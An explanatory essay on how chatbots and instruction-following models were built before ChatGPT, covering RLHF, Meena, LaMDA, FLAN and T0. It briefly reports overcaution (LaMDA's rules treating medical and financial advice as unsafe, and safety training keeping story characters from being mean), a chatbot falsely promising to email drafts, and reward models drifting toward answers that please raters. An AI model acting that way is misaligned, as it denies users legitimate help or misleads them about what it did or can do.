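# Chatbots and instruction-following language models built outside OpenAI before ChatGPT

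## What is being asked, and what had OpenAI built by November 2022?

Between January 2020 and November 2022, several organisations built language models that could hold a conversation or carry out a written instruction. Google made Meena, LaMDA and FLAN. Meta, which owns Facebook, made the BlenderBot series, and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, made Sparrow. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, trained an assistant that it kept in-house. BigScience, an open collaboration of academic and industrial researchers, published T0. Most people never used any of these models, but they did hear of ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

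OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The researchers who developed RLHF at OpenAI were motivated partly by AI safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented an early version as a step towards "building safe AI systems". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that they were motivated partly by a longer-term worry about AI systems that do something other than what people want.

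The argument over ChatGPT's timing is about whether OpenAI's RLHF research brought usable chatbots forward, and if so by how long. If RLHF turned an awkward text predictor into a mass product, then safety researchers helped start a commercial race that many of them feared. That criticism mostly fails if other companies would have had a similar chatbot within months, or could have built one without RLHF.

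### From text predictor to assistant

Suppose a user types: "Write a polite email to my landlord about the broken boiler."

A base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, mostly on web pages. On the web, a line like the user's might well appear in a list of writing exercises, so a likely continuation is another exercise, perhaps about a noisy neighbour, instead of the email. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of some random web page.

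Prompting changes the text before the request without changing the model. The user pastes in two or three other requests, each followed by a good email, and then adds the one about the boiler. An email is then the most likely continuation. This works, but it takes some skill. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, needed a well-prompted GPT-3 to compare with their own model, two of them held a competition and spent an hour each looking for the best opening text, which is more work than someone with a broken boiler will do for one email.

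Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model itself. People write the emails that a good assistant would write, and further training on these examples makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 training prompts for this step. Instruction tuning, the approach used for FLAN and T0, is the same kind of training on many different tasks, each phrased as a written instruction, such as "translate this sentence" or "decide whether this review is positive." The tasks may not include emails to landlords, but the hope is that a model trained on enough instructions will also follow new ones.

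Picking the better of two emails is quicker and easier than writing a good one, so labellers (the people paid for such judgements) read several emails answering the same request and rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give any email a score. In RLHF, the language model then writes new emails, the reward model scores them without a person having to read them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring emails become more likely.

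Reranking is another way to use such scores, and it takes less training than RLHF. The model might draft sixteen emails. A scoring model then rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. This doesn't change the language model itself. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a similar system at Google, in which classifiers trained on crowdworkers' ratings removed unsafe candidates and ranked the rest. Google was therefore using models trained on human judgements to score answers, without any reinforcement learning. Reranking needs extra computation for every reply, because the model writes several drafts, while RLHF needs it mainly during training.

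### The two formulas

The reward model learns by minimising this quantity:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the email the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $D$ is the collection of such comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model gives email $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ of the difference in scores is the predicted probability that the labeller picks $y_w$. The logarithm is natural.

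If the model scores one email 2 and another 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, which means a predicted 73% chance that a labeller will choose the higher-scored email. The loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chooses that email and about 1.31 otherwise, and training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to predict who wins.

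To train InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to each request, which yields six to 36 pairs. The reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs as separate examples, so they trained on all the pairs from one request together and averaged the loss over them.

RLHF proper then adjusts the language model to maximise:

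$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$P$ is a collection of requests. $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable numbers $\phi$, answers request $x$ with email $y$, and $y\sim\pi_\phi$ means that this model wrote the email. $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the same email under the starting model, which supervised fine-tuning produced and which stays fixed. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an email that has become a hundred times more likely than it was under the starting model loses about 0.46 points of reward.

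The penalty for drifting from the original model is needed because the reward model was trained only on fairly ordinary emails. It might give a very high score to an email that thanks the landlord forty times, and without the penalty the language model would drift towards writing it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) expected unconstrained training to produce incoherent text, and found that letting the model drift further raised its score but made its writing less natural. The penalty also keeps the model from settling on a single stock answer. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text well, after RLHF worsened its results on some standard language tests.

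Neither formula includes a measure of truth. Training increases labellers' predicted approval, which their habits can influence. The summarising models that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

### OpenAI's line of work

- June 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind published the method for simulated robots and Atari games. DeepMind's announcement, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, came out on 12 June and OpenAI's a day later. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between short video clips.
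- September 2019: Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, for continuing text in a given style and for summaries.
- September 2020: Stiennon and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and labellers preferred the results to the summaries that the posts' own writers had supplied.
- January 2021: OpenAI gave customers an early InstructGPT, which it had trained on demonstrations alone.
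- 27 January 2022: InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's paid interface for developers (the API). The full paper followed in March.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) described the method as that of InstructGPT with small changes in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the older InstructGPT data. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year.

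OpenAI's January announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), was about RLHF, but a footnote said that the models on sale came from "a similar but slightly different training method". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and the comments beneath it record that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, its main instruction-following model for much of 2022, by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Outsiders had assumed for months that the models on sale were trained with RLHF. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the successor, text-davinci-003, but that model was still new when VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered it on the day of ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's paying customers had therefore barely used models trained with RLHF, although the method was five years old by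 then.

### What existed elsewhere

Other laboratories built their systems in the same period. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) put the chatbot described in *BlenderBot 3* on a public web page. DeepMind kept Sparrow internal, but when ChatGPT appeared, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* presented Sparrow as the obvious comparison because it too had learned from human feedback and could also search the internet.

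| Published | System | Builder | What came on top of next-word prediction | RLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | Reranking by the model's own probabilities | No |
| April 2020 | BlenderBot | Meta (then Facebook) | SFT on crowdworkers' conversations | No |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | Instruction tuning | No |
| October 2021 | T0 | BigScience | Instruction tuning | No |
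| December 2021 | First research assistant | Anthropic | A long prompt, then training to behave as if the prompt were there | No |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | SFT, safety filter, reranking, search | No |
| April 2022 | Second research assistant | Anthropic | RLHF | Yes |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | SFT on many tasks, search, long-term memory | No |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | RLHF, search | Yes |

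These are the months in which the papers came out, which can be long after the systems worked. OpenAI's customers were trying a version of InstructGPT fourteen months before its paper came out. A gap of a few months between two rows is therefore weak evidence of who was ahead.

### What counts as a usable chatbot

A usable chatbot here means a public assistant that a layperson can use for everyday tasks and that misbehaves rarely enough for its owner to keep it online. This excludes systems that only employees could try, and systems that can chat about films but can't write an email to a landlord. Whether a chatbot misbehaves rarely enough depends on the owner as much as on the model, because a company with more to lose will tolerate less. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, made this point when she told MIT Technology Review that a single factual error had become a big issue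 for Google and Microsoft because people expected a search engine (Heaven 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

On this definition, a chatbot has three possible arrival dates: when a laboratory has a good enough model, when the public can use it, and when the public notices it. At OpenAI, the model came first. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between those models and ChatGPT, although ChatGPT was easier to use. Their colleague Liam Fedus partly disagreed, or at least had a different emphasis, saying that the added conversational data had made a big difference. If Fedus was right, the first good enough model is newer than the GPT-3.5 base model it was built on.

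ChatGPT attracted attention almost at once, which OpenAI had not expected. According to an account posted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users in five days. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* later discusses whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage for the company.

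### Three different might-have-beens

"Without OpenAI's RLHF work" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

(A) OpenAI has RLHF but decides not to release ChatGPT. All the research still happens, the papers are out, and the models are on the API. The question is then who else would have opened a chat page to the public, and how soon.

(B) OpenAI does only supervised training. It still has GPT-3.5, its contractors and their example conversations, so it can still launch a chatbot, though presumably a somewhat worse one. It is unclear whether people would have liked that chatbot or whether OpenAI would have dared to keep it online. The InstructGPT paper measured a real gain from RLHF over supervised training, but not how the public would have reacted to the weaker model. Customers paid for text-davinci-002, a supervised model, so it is a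 natural experiment on this question, though a slightly contaminated one because some of the models that produced its training data may have gone through RLHF. One commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported asking Leike where the top-rated answers in that data came from. Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models.

(C) No safety-motivated researcher anywhere develops RLHF for language models. This removes not only OpenAI's work but also Anthropic's second assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow. Someone with other motives would have had to develop it. Researchers were certainly already exploring the idea. Christiano and colleagues listed several papers from 2011 onwards on learning from human ratings and rankings, and claimed that their own contribution was to scale this up to modern deep learning. Ziegler and colleagues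 cited earlier work that trained translation and dialogue systems on human feedback. They also cited a separate team, Böhm and colleagues, which was learning a reward for summaries from human ratings at the same time. We can't tell from this work when somebody would have tried RLHF on a model the size of GPT-3.

Evidence about one of these is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Anthropic had an RLHF assistant by April 2022, which is a good reason to think that a world without the ChatGPT release (A) would soon have had a similar chatbot. It isn't evidence about a world in which safety researchers never took up RLHF (C), because Anthropic's assistant wouldn't have existed in that world. The shock of December 2022 shows how much the release of a free chat page mattered, but a million sign-ups don't show how much of the shock was due to RLHF, which is the question in (B).

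## How did Google's LaMDA hold a conversation without reinforcement learning?

Google used human ratings to choose among LaMDA's drafts and trained the model to look up information. Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, had conversed surprisingly well with even simpler methods.

### Meena

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Meena was trained only to predict the next message, using 40 billion words of public social media conversation.

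Crowdworkers then chatted with Meena and judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit many other remarks. Without the test for specificity, a chatbot could score well by giving generic replies. The researchers showed this with a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers rated 70% of its replies sensible and none specific.

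The headline score is the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for each of two well-known older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot. Reranking raised Meena's score by about ten points compared with sending a single draft. For every reply, Meena drafted 20 candidates and sent the one to which it gave the highest probability, so no human judgement went into the choice.

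The versions of Meena that predicted text best also scored best with the crowdworkers, and the relationship was close ($R^2 = 0.93$). Adiwardana and colleagues measured prediction by perplexity, which was 10.2 for the best version. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explain perplexity as roughly the number of options the model is choosing between for each next word. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that better prediction alone might be enough to reach human-level scores.

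The test was fairly easy, though. Its fixed set of conversation openings was mostly small talk, with no arithmetic or factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. Meena also repeated itself towards the end of about a third of the open-ended chats, until the researchers added a rule that deleted repetitive drafts. Even so, employees stuck at home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*.

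### A bigger base model

Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and published the full paper the following January. By then, Google researchers were already using the model in their papers without naming it. According to *Google LaMDA LLM*, an online index of this work, they weren't allowed to confirm that the 137-billion-parameter model in those papers was LaMDA.

The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Thoppilan and colleagues assembled 1.56 trillion words of text for it, nearly 40 times as much as Meena had. Half was conversation from public forums, and the rest came from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. This broader mix made LaMDA's base model a general language model as well as a chatbot. Training took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU-v3 chips. The reported number of training steps covers only about a quarter of the text, so the model learned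 from far fewer words than Google collected.

By the LaMDA paper's estimate, training LaMDA took about 13% more computation than training GPT-3. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier tests in which the two models performed similarly on a range of language tasks. Google therefore started with a model about as good as the one OpenAI had when it began work on InstructGPT.

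### One reply, step by step

1. The model drafts several replies to the conversation so far. The base model drew 16, choosing each word or part of a word at random from the 40 likeliest.
2. The same model estimates how likely crowdworkers would be to call each draft safe, sensible, specific and interesting.
3. The system throws away any draft whose safety estimate is below a threshold.
4. It ranks the remaining drafts by this score:

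$$3\times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

5. The model checks the winning draft's factual claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrites the draft if necessary.

The paper's introduction puts the fact check before the final ranking, but its worked example starts from a single draft, as here.

For the second step, Google trained the model on lines of text that each contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. To score a new draft, the system adds the word "sensible" after it and reads off the probability that the next item is a 1. The model thus judges a reply by predicting the next word, as it does when writing one. Scoring takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the draft and only has to handle a few more words.

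Suppose a user writes, "I'm 40 and I've decided to learn to swim." The drafts, the probabilities and the safety threshold of 0.80 below are invented.

| Draft | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.04 |
| "Good for you! Lots of pools run beginners' classes for adults." | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 3.85 |
| "I swam to the moon once and my towel got dusty." | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2.35 |
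| "Jump in at the deep end and you'll soon work it out." | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 4.15 |

The advice to jump in at the deep end has the highest score, but it fails the safety threshold and is removed before ranking, so the user sees the reply about beginners' classes. With equal weights, the joke about the moon (1.35) would have ranked above "That's nice" (1.10). Counting sensibleness three times puts the dull reply ahead of the absurd one. Thoppilan and colleagues report that a weight of three worked well but give no theoretical reason for it.

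These predicted ratings serve much the same purpose as the reward model's scores in RLHF, but Google had its raters judge one reply at a time and used the scores mainly to choose among draft replies.

Google did use the scores to choose some of LaMDA's training data. Models trained to predict human ratings scored 2.5 million turns of conversation from the original text collection, and Google trained LaMDA to imitate the 800,000 that scored well. This is supervised fine-tuning, but on examples that the rating models had selected. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 on selected examples, though earlier models had written some of them.

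### Looking things up

A fluent model will still make false statements, and rating its replies for sensibleness catches only some of them. Google therefore had crowdworkers talk with LaMDA, spot claims that needed checking, type search queries and rewrite the replies using what they found. The model then learned to imitate both the queries and the rewriting.

When LaMDA checks a draft, the first word of its output determines whether the rest goes to the tools or to the user. The tools take a line of text and return any results they can produce from it. For example, the calculator returns 7856 for "135+7721". This repeats until the model sends text to the user or reaches a maximum number of queries, which was four in the paper's main example.

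In that example, one of the researchers asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft reply praised them and added that she was one of the artists who had inspired Miró. This is plausible but almost certainly false, because by the paper's dates Miró's working life ended before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition. The model sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" to the search system, which returned a passage from an Australian gallery's catalogue about her coming to art late in life. The model repeated the query and got the next result, about her practice of avant-garde Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. The final reply left out Miró and mentioned the flower arranging, with a link to the catalogue.

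The search results didn't mention the claim about Miró, and the model replaced it with something they did mention. This is a good practice, but it depends on the model identifying which part of its draft needs checking. In another published dialogue, LaMDA correctly said there was no evidence Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, but a few messages later it said he had brought back Moon rocks.

### How much labelling this took

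| Purpose | Conversations | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6,400 | Five people rated each reply as sensible, specific and interesting |
| Safety | 8,000 | Three people checked each reply against a list of rules |
| Groundedness | 4,000 | People wrote search queries and corrected the replies |
| Use of tools | 1,000 | People marked queries and corrections as right or wrong |

The paper gives the size of the quality data as 121,000 turns in the main text but 61,000 in a summary table. The lower figure can't be the total, because 6,400 conversations of at least 14 turns each make at least 89,600 turns. Most likely, the higher figure includes both sides of each conversation and the lower one includes only LaMDA's replies, the only turns that needed ratings.

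By either count this is a small amount of data, which Thoppilan and colleagues put at less than 0.001% of the data used for the original training. The further training took 36 hours on 64 chips, about 0.2% of the chip time that the base model needed. The money and effort went into hiring and instructing the raters, which Thoppilan and colleagues call expensive and slow. But any company that could afford the base model could afford this too, so cost can't explain why there were so few systems like LaMDA.

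### How well did it work?

The quality test reused Meena's set of 1,477 short conversations, each with up to three turns. The safety test used 1,458 turns that the researchers had held back from conversations in which people tried to provoke the model. Groundedness is the share of replies, among those that make claims about the world, whose claims are supported by known sources. The groundedness test used 784 turns of conversation on various topics. Crowdworkers judged all the replies. Thoppilan and colleagues write that Google deliberately made the safety and groundedness tests especially hard, so the failure rates in ordinary use would probably have been lower.

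| Percentage of replies rated | Base model, 2 billion | Base model, 137 billion | LaMDA, 2 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 46.5 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 10.8 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 45.0 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 73.2 |

These results only partly support the hope, raised by Meena, that better prediction would be enough. Making the base model almost 70 times bigger raised its safety score by about three points, while fine-tuning the largest model added seven. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected this, because a model that predicts web text well also predicts its nasty parts well. The smallest fine-tuned LaMDA beat the largest base model on every measure in the table except groundedness, where size helped a lot, perhaps because bigger models remember more facts.

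Training for quality and safety alone raised LaMDA's groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9%, and training it to search added only about five more points. A reply is grounded if a known source supports it. Search also let LaMDA cite its sources, which it did in 65% of the replies that made claims about the world beyond common knowledge. Neither number measures truth directly, because a source can be wrong.

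LaMDA remained well below the crowdworkers on safety and groundedness when the crowdworkers could use the same search tools. It scored higher than they did on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight, since nobody had trained the crowdworkers or paid them extra to give interesting answers.

LaMDA scored 92.3% for sensibleness, so about one reply in 13 made no sense. If these failures were independent, 55% of conversations with ten LaMDA replies would contain at least one. Failures probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the test conversations were very short, and longer ones are harder, which would raise it.

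The finished LaMDA differed from the base model in both its training and how it picked among drafts. The paper reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Google also did not compare LaMDA with a version trained by RLHF. The results therefore show that a chatbot could become much more coherent and much safer without RLHF, but not whether RLHF would have done better with the same labels.

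### Could LaMDA have written the email to the landlord?

A reply could do well on all three of LaMDA's measures of quality, which were sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, without helping the user. For example, if a user asked for a polite email about a broken boiler, LaMDA might reply, "Oh no, in this weather? My last landlord took three weeks to fix ours, and I ended up showering at the gym." That reply is sensible, specific and mildly interesting, but the user still doesn't have an email. Google had trained LaMDA to make good conversation, and half of its pretraining data was conversation from forums.

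The safety rules had a similar effect. They counted medical advice as unsafe, along with financial advice about things like taxes, loans and insurance, which ruled out much of what people now ask chatbots. This is understandable, since Google (2021) said when it announced LaMDA that it expected to put the model's conversational features into its products.

Thoppilan and colleagues measured helpfulness in only two roles. In one, LaMDA played Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain, and in the other it recommended music. A reply counted as helpful if the user found it useful and could confirm with a search that it was correct. By this measure, 65% of LaMDA's replies as Everest and 57% as the music adviser were helpful, compared with 18% and 31% for the base model with the same prompts. Fine-tuning therefore made LaMDA much more useful, as well as more agreeable. But these are easy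 roles, the test covered only 600 replies across all four versions, and LaMDA still failed more than a third of the time. About 30% of its replies as Everest included facts that nobody could trace to a source.

For ordinary assistant tasks, the paper gives only sample conversations, which the researchers selected. The results are mixed. LaMDA wrote a correct Python function for reversing a piece of text, but made mistakes in a version that was supposed to use no extra memory. When the user asked for the same thing in C++, it left out the function that does the reversing. It added two large numbers correctly but got a subtraction problem about apples wrong. It also left the lime juice out of a recipe for key lime pie.

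The evidence about code is better. Google's announcement lists program synthesis (getting a model to write programs) among the research uses of LaMDA's base model. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), people worked on 50 short programming problems by talking to a Google model whose prompt included a few examples of such conversations. The model solved 30% of the problems unaided, 55% after one human hint and over 65% after up to four. This looks a lot like how people later used ChatGPT for programming, although somebody had to understand the code well enough to give the hints.

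The best test of LaMDA as a writing assistant was in fiction writing. Coenen, Davis and colleagues (2021) proposed *Wordcraft*, a text editor in which a single conversational model would continue a story, suggest other wordings or change the style. They didn't train the model for any of these tasks. Each button had a hidden prompt with a few worked examples, so the writer could select a sentence and ask for it to be "more melodramatic" without knowing anything about prompting. In principle, a company could have added a button for polite emails in the same way.

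Ippolito and colleagues commissioned 13 professional writers to use this editor, running on LaMDA, for eight weeks. The writers got real use out of it for brainstorming and for inventing details. Ken Liu, a short story writer, liked the chat window as a thesaurus and general research assistant. Their complaints were extensive, though:

- Nearly all of them found the prose bland, and several compared it to beginners' fan fiction.
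- Results were hard to predict. A request to rewrite a passage in the style of Gertrude Stein worked well enough, but the same request for Franz Kafka failed.
- The model could take in only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, including the hidden examples, so it lost track of longer stories.
- The examples leaked. Several contained the name Sarah, and the editor tried to put a Sarah into every participant's story.
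- The chat window offered to email a draft, create a document or get back to the writer in a few days, none of which it could do.

Wole Talabi, another of the writers, found the chatbot too inaccurate to help in most contexts and wasted time working out how to phrase questions. The safety training also seemed to get in the way, as one writer noticed that the editor tended to keep characters from being mean. The thirteen novelists, poets and comedians were an unusually demanding audience, and bland prose matters little in a routine letter about a boiler. Inaccuracy and false promises are more serious because they would bother anyone.

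On this evidence, LaMDA could probably have written the email much of the time, particularly with a few examples in its prompt, but it was still too erratic to be a general assistant. Google doesn't seem to have been trying very hard to build one. Dean told Patel that the company looked at chatbots from the point of view of search, where factual errors were the main problem. He said it hadn't quite appreciated how useful they could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as help with a note to a vet.

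Nothing in LaMDA's method seems to have limited it to small talk. Google could have asked its crowdworkers whether each reply did what the user had asked, trained the model to predict their answers, and given that prediction a large weight in the ranking. Google researchers did train the same base model to follow written instructions, which produced FLAN, but the published LaMDA didn't include that training. How good the combination would have been is a guess. It is much clearer that a chatbot able to hold a decent conversation would still have existed by January 2022 if no safety-motivated researcher had developed RLHF, because Google built LaMDA without it.

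## Did training on written instructions, as in FLAN and T0, produce an assistant?

Instruction tuning did not quite produce an assistant. It taught models to do what a short written request asked, which base models mostly couldn't do, but the requests came from academic datasets. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those datasets, the resulting model was much worse at what customers wanted than a GPT-3 trained on far fewer, better-chosen examples.

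### One email, several instructions

Language researchers had built hundreds of datasets for training and testing narrow skills. One contains emails and their subject lines. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used this and 61 other public datasets to train a Google model called FLAN. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps that a program fills in.

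Suppose one item is an email to a landlord with the subject line "No hot water since Monday". The email and the wording below are invented to show how one item becomes several training examples.

| What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| The email, then "What would be a good subject line for this?" | No hot water since Monday |
| "Sum up this message in a few words, as a subject line", then the email | No hot water since Monday |
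| "Write an email with the subject line 'No hot water since Monday'." | The email |

The request to write the email reverses the original task. Wei and colleagues included up to three such templates per dataset for variety, so a collection of narrow tasks can contain a little open-ended writing. During training, a program picks one of the ten templates at random for each item. The method takes little work because the datasets already contain the answers and people only have to write the templates.

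When a task has a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the instruction ends with a list of the options. Without the list, a model might split the probability of the right answer among "yes", "yeah" and "that's right", and a wrong answer with only one common wording could have a higher probability than any of them.

### FLAN

FLAN started from LaMDA's base model, without the dialogue training. Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on both Meena and LaMDA, helped start FLAN, so Google's chatbot researchers and those training models on instructions knew about each other's work.

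The base model was very poor at following plain instructions. Asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It scored near zero on most tasks that required writing when Wei and colleagues phrased them as instructions. They therefore tested the base model with the kind of prompts that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which look more like ordinary web text.

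To check whether FLAN could follow unfamiliar instructions, Wei and colleagues sorted the 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Before testing translation, they trained a version of FLAN on only the other clusters. They did the same for each kind of task they tested, so the published results come from several models, each trained without the kind of task it was tested on. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips and added less than 2% to the number of training steps.

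A test is zero-shot when the prompt contains the request but no worked examples. In zero-shot tests, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count slightly favors FLAN because it uses the template that scored best for each dataset on a separate set of practice questions. The FLAN scores below are averages over all the templates.

| Zero-shot test | Base model | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
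| OpenBookQA, four-choice questions (% correct) | 41.8 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| French to English (BLEU, a translation score out of 100) | 7.2 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| Winogrande, working out what a word refers to (% correct) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |

In the translation test, FLAN scored five times as high as the base model, even though this version of FLAN had not been trained on translation. With five worked translations in its prompt, the base model scored 34.7, almost the same as FLAN with none. The base model could evidently already translate French, and instruction tuning made it do so on request, without examples that a layperson wouldn't think to supply. Wei and colleagues hoped the method would make large models more accessible to non-technical users.

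Training on written instructions didn't help on Winogrande, whose questions amount to finishing a sentence. A base model does that anyway, so an instruction adds little. FLAN improved on the base model in only three of seven tasks of this sort.

Wei and colleagues then changed parts of the recipe to see which ones mattered:

- **Kinds of task.** Results on unseen tasks generally improved as they went from one training cluster to seven, with no sign of levelling off. Sentiment analysis was the exception and added almost nothing.
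- **Instructions.** FLAN averaged 55.2 across four kinds of unseen task. A model that trained on the same questions and answers without any instructions averaged 37.3. When each question carried only the name of its dataset, the average was about 47.
- **Size.** Tuning helped the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Models of 8 billion and below got worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because learning the 40 or so training tasks used up their capacity.
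- **Wording.** Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers, since they had written ten to stop the model from fixating on one phrasing.

FLAN still failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. It did write a short story about a carrot, but the researchers had set a minimum length, generated sixteen drafts and picked the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The minimum length suggests that FLAN tended to stop early, as one might expect of a model trained on so many subject lines and yes-or-no questions.

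### T0

Instruction tuning also worked well on BigScience's T0, which was published a month after FLAN and had 11 billion parameters. Very few organisations could have used the method if it had worked only on models with tens of billions. Sanh, Webson and colleagues described T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They built it on T5, an earlier Google model with an encoder-decoder design, in which one half of the network processes the request and the other half generates the answer. T5 had learned by filling in missing pieces of text, so they used a version with some extra training in next-word prediction.

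BigScience asked the research community to write instructions. Thirty-six people at 24 institutions in eight countries contributed 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, although the main T0 model was trained on only 39 of these datasets. The organisers encouraged contributors to be creative. For the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, one contributor wrote as a Quora administrator who wanted to know whether two posts could be merged. This wording is much closer to how someone would talk to an assistant than "Are these sentences paraphrases?"

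T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task it had not been trained on, though it was about one sixteenth of GPT-3's size. Sanh and colleagues reported the median score across all their wordings rather than the best one. They also tested GPT-3 on ten wordings of a single yes-or-no task. It got 58.8% correct with one wording and a median of 53% with the other nine, barely better than chance. T0 seemed less sensitive to wording, which is important for a product aimed at the public.

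Even a 3-billion-parameter version of T0 benefited from the training, which is hard to reconcile with FLAN's results at 8 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggested that T5's gap-filling training had made it a better starting point, or that their more varied prompts had helped, but tested neither explanation. They published the models and the prompts, so from October 2021 anyone with the right hardware could run a model that followed simple instructions.

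T0's scores are weak evidence of how well it wrote, though. In all 11 tests, the researchers calculated how likely T0 was to give each of the offered answers and counted the most likely one as its choice, so T0 could have beaten GPT-3 on every test without being able to write a decent sentence. BigScience also left out datasets in programming languages and in human languages other than English, so T0 was not trained to give the coding help that later became a main use of chatbots.

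### Bigger collections of tasks

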